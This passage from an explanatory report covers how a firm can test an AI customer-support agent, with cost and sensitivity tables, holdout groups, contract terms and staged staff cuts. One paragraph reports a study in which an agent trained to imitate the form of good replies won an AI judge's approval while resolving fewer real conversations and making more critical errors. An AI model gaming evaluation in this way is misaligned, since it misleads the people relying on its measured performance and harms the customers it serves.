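| Severe errors | $0 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $528,000 | $636,000 |
| Compared with $600,000 | $300,000 saved | $72,000 saved | $36,000 lost |

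Even the $72,000 assumes that the 9,000 customers who gave up cost the firm nothing. If each costs $8, the saving disappears.

A change in any of the other inputs can also turn the saving into a loss. The next table shows the result of changing each one while the rest stay the same.

| Input | Value in the calculation | Value at which the $72,000 saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fee per counted resolution | $1 | $2.20 |
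| Customers who come back | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Minutes per hard contact | 14 | 16.4 |
| Extra severe errors a month | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Cost of each customer who gave up | $0 | $8 |

The result depends mostly on the last three rows, because the contract sets the fee and the number of returning customers would have to triple to erase the saving. Hard contacts would need to take only 17% longer than before to erase it, and the firm can measure that from its own logs within weeks. The costs of severe errors and of customers who gave up are much harder to estimate, and the vendor's dashboard covers neither. Smaller changes can also combine to erase the saving, for example if hard contacts take 15.2 minutes and each customer who gave up costs $4.

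A better AI agent could also improve the result. If it properly resolved 10,000 of the hard contacts each month, the firm would pay $1 instead of $10.50 for each and save another $95,000. That would turn even the $36,000 loss into a $59,000 saving. A firm that gets a bad result should therefore repeat the test when the product improves.

### What the test costs

The test's running costs are small. If the AI agent saves $84,000 a month before counting severe errors, serving a tenth of customers the old way gives up $8,400 of that. The 500 reviews, at four minutes each, cost $1,500, and 400 calls to each group cost $3,000. The total is $12,900 a month, or $77,400 over six months.

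Delay costs much more. The invented firm has 100 support workers, each costing $6,000 a month, and needs only 76 after launch. Keeping the other 24 for a six-month test would cost $864,000. A finance director could reasonably object to that, but the firm only needs to keep enough people to serve the holdout group properly and to take over if the AI agent does worse than expected.

### When the model or the incentive changes

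A vendor may replace the underlying model several times during a long test. The holdout group helps because both groups are measured over the same months, but the result will average several versions. The firm should record which version handled each contact and repeat its rehearsal after every change, because an upgrade can make results worse for a particular firm. On Li and colleagues' car insurance tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 63% of attempts and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 47%. After the decision, the firm can keep a smaller holdout group permanently.

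Any measure in the test can become a target. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping repeat contacts low gains by recording a second call as a new issue. Stoianov and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained one AI agent partly to match the form of good staff replies. A model acting as judge preferred this agent's answers to those of the final agent in 74% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. With real customers, however, this agent closed a smaller share of conversations without staff (78.6%, against 84.4% for the final agent), and reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the final agent.

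A holdout comparison is harder to manipulate than a single rate, but a manager could still improve the result by neglecting the customers in the holdout group. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result should assign the customers, make the calls and choose the contacts for review.

A client can put much of this into its contract with the vendor. It could ask for the right to run a holdout group, a full export of conversations, notice before a model changes, and a fee based on the difference between the groups instead of the vendor's count. A vendor confident in its product should welcome that fee, although it would have to trust the client's data.

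Some companies already run parts of this test voluntarily, as Alibaba did with its random assignment and the referral company did with its limit on critical errors. The rules in Spain and California described earlier cover access to a person, and Spain's also cover complaint handling and audits of published service figures. A regulator could go further and ask a bank or an electricity company for its holdout results before the company closes a phone line.

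### Cutting in stages

In a staged plan, the firm gives the AI agent one type of contact at a time and stops replacing workers who leave. If a measure falls below its minimum, the firm pauses the next stage and starts hiring again. The invented firm would get down to 76 workers this way in about nine months. The table compares that with cutting to 40 at once based on the original scorecard and then rehiring 36, using the earlier costs of $8,000 per dismissal and $6,000 per new worker.

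| | Cut to 40, then rehire 36 | Stop replacing leavers until 76 remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals | $480,000 | $0 |
| Recruitment and training | $216,000 | $0 |
| Wages for staff the firm doesn't need | $0 | $648,000 |
| Total | $696,000 | $648,000 |
| Contacts that nobody can answer | About 22,000 a month until the new staff start | None |

The wage figure assumes that the AI agent takes all its contacts from the first day, so the surplus falls steadily from 24 workers to none. In money alone, the two plans are nearly equal. A firm that knew from the start that it needed 76 people would spend less than under either plan, by dismissing 24 at a cost of $192,000. Knowing the right number early is therefore worth around half a million dollars, and the firm can get close to that number with an estimate from last year's records.

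That estimate can still be wrong, and a firm can correct a slow cut more cheaply than a fast one. In the meantime, the surplus workers can review transcripts, call the customers who went quiet and shorten the queues. But the firm doesn't choose who leaves during a slow cut. Workers who hear that the team is shrinking may look for other jobs, and the best of them will probably find one first.

A firm can partly measure the expertise it loses when support staff leave. Stoianov and colleagues had a language model split 2,760 replies by support staff into 8,680 factual claims, then check each claim against the documents and customer records that their AI agent could use. The model could fully confirm only about three quarters of the claims, and 45% of the replies contained at least one claim or question that it couldn't settle. About half of the unconfirmed claims concerned customer records that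 were missing or incomplete. Others relied on unwritten rules. Guided by these gaps and the staff's replies, the company rewrote its documents and extended the agent's tools. A firm can do the same before it lets anyone go, while the people who know the unwritten rules can still explain them.
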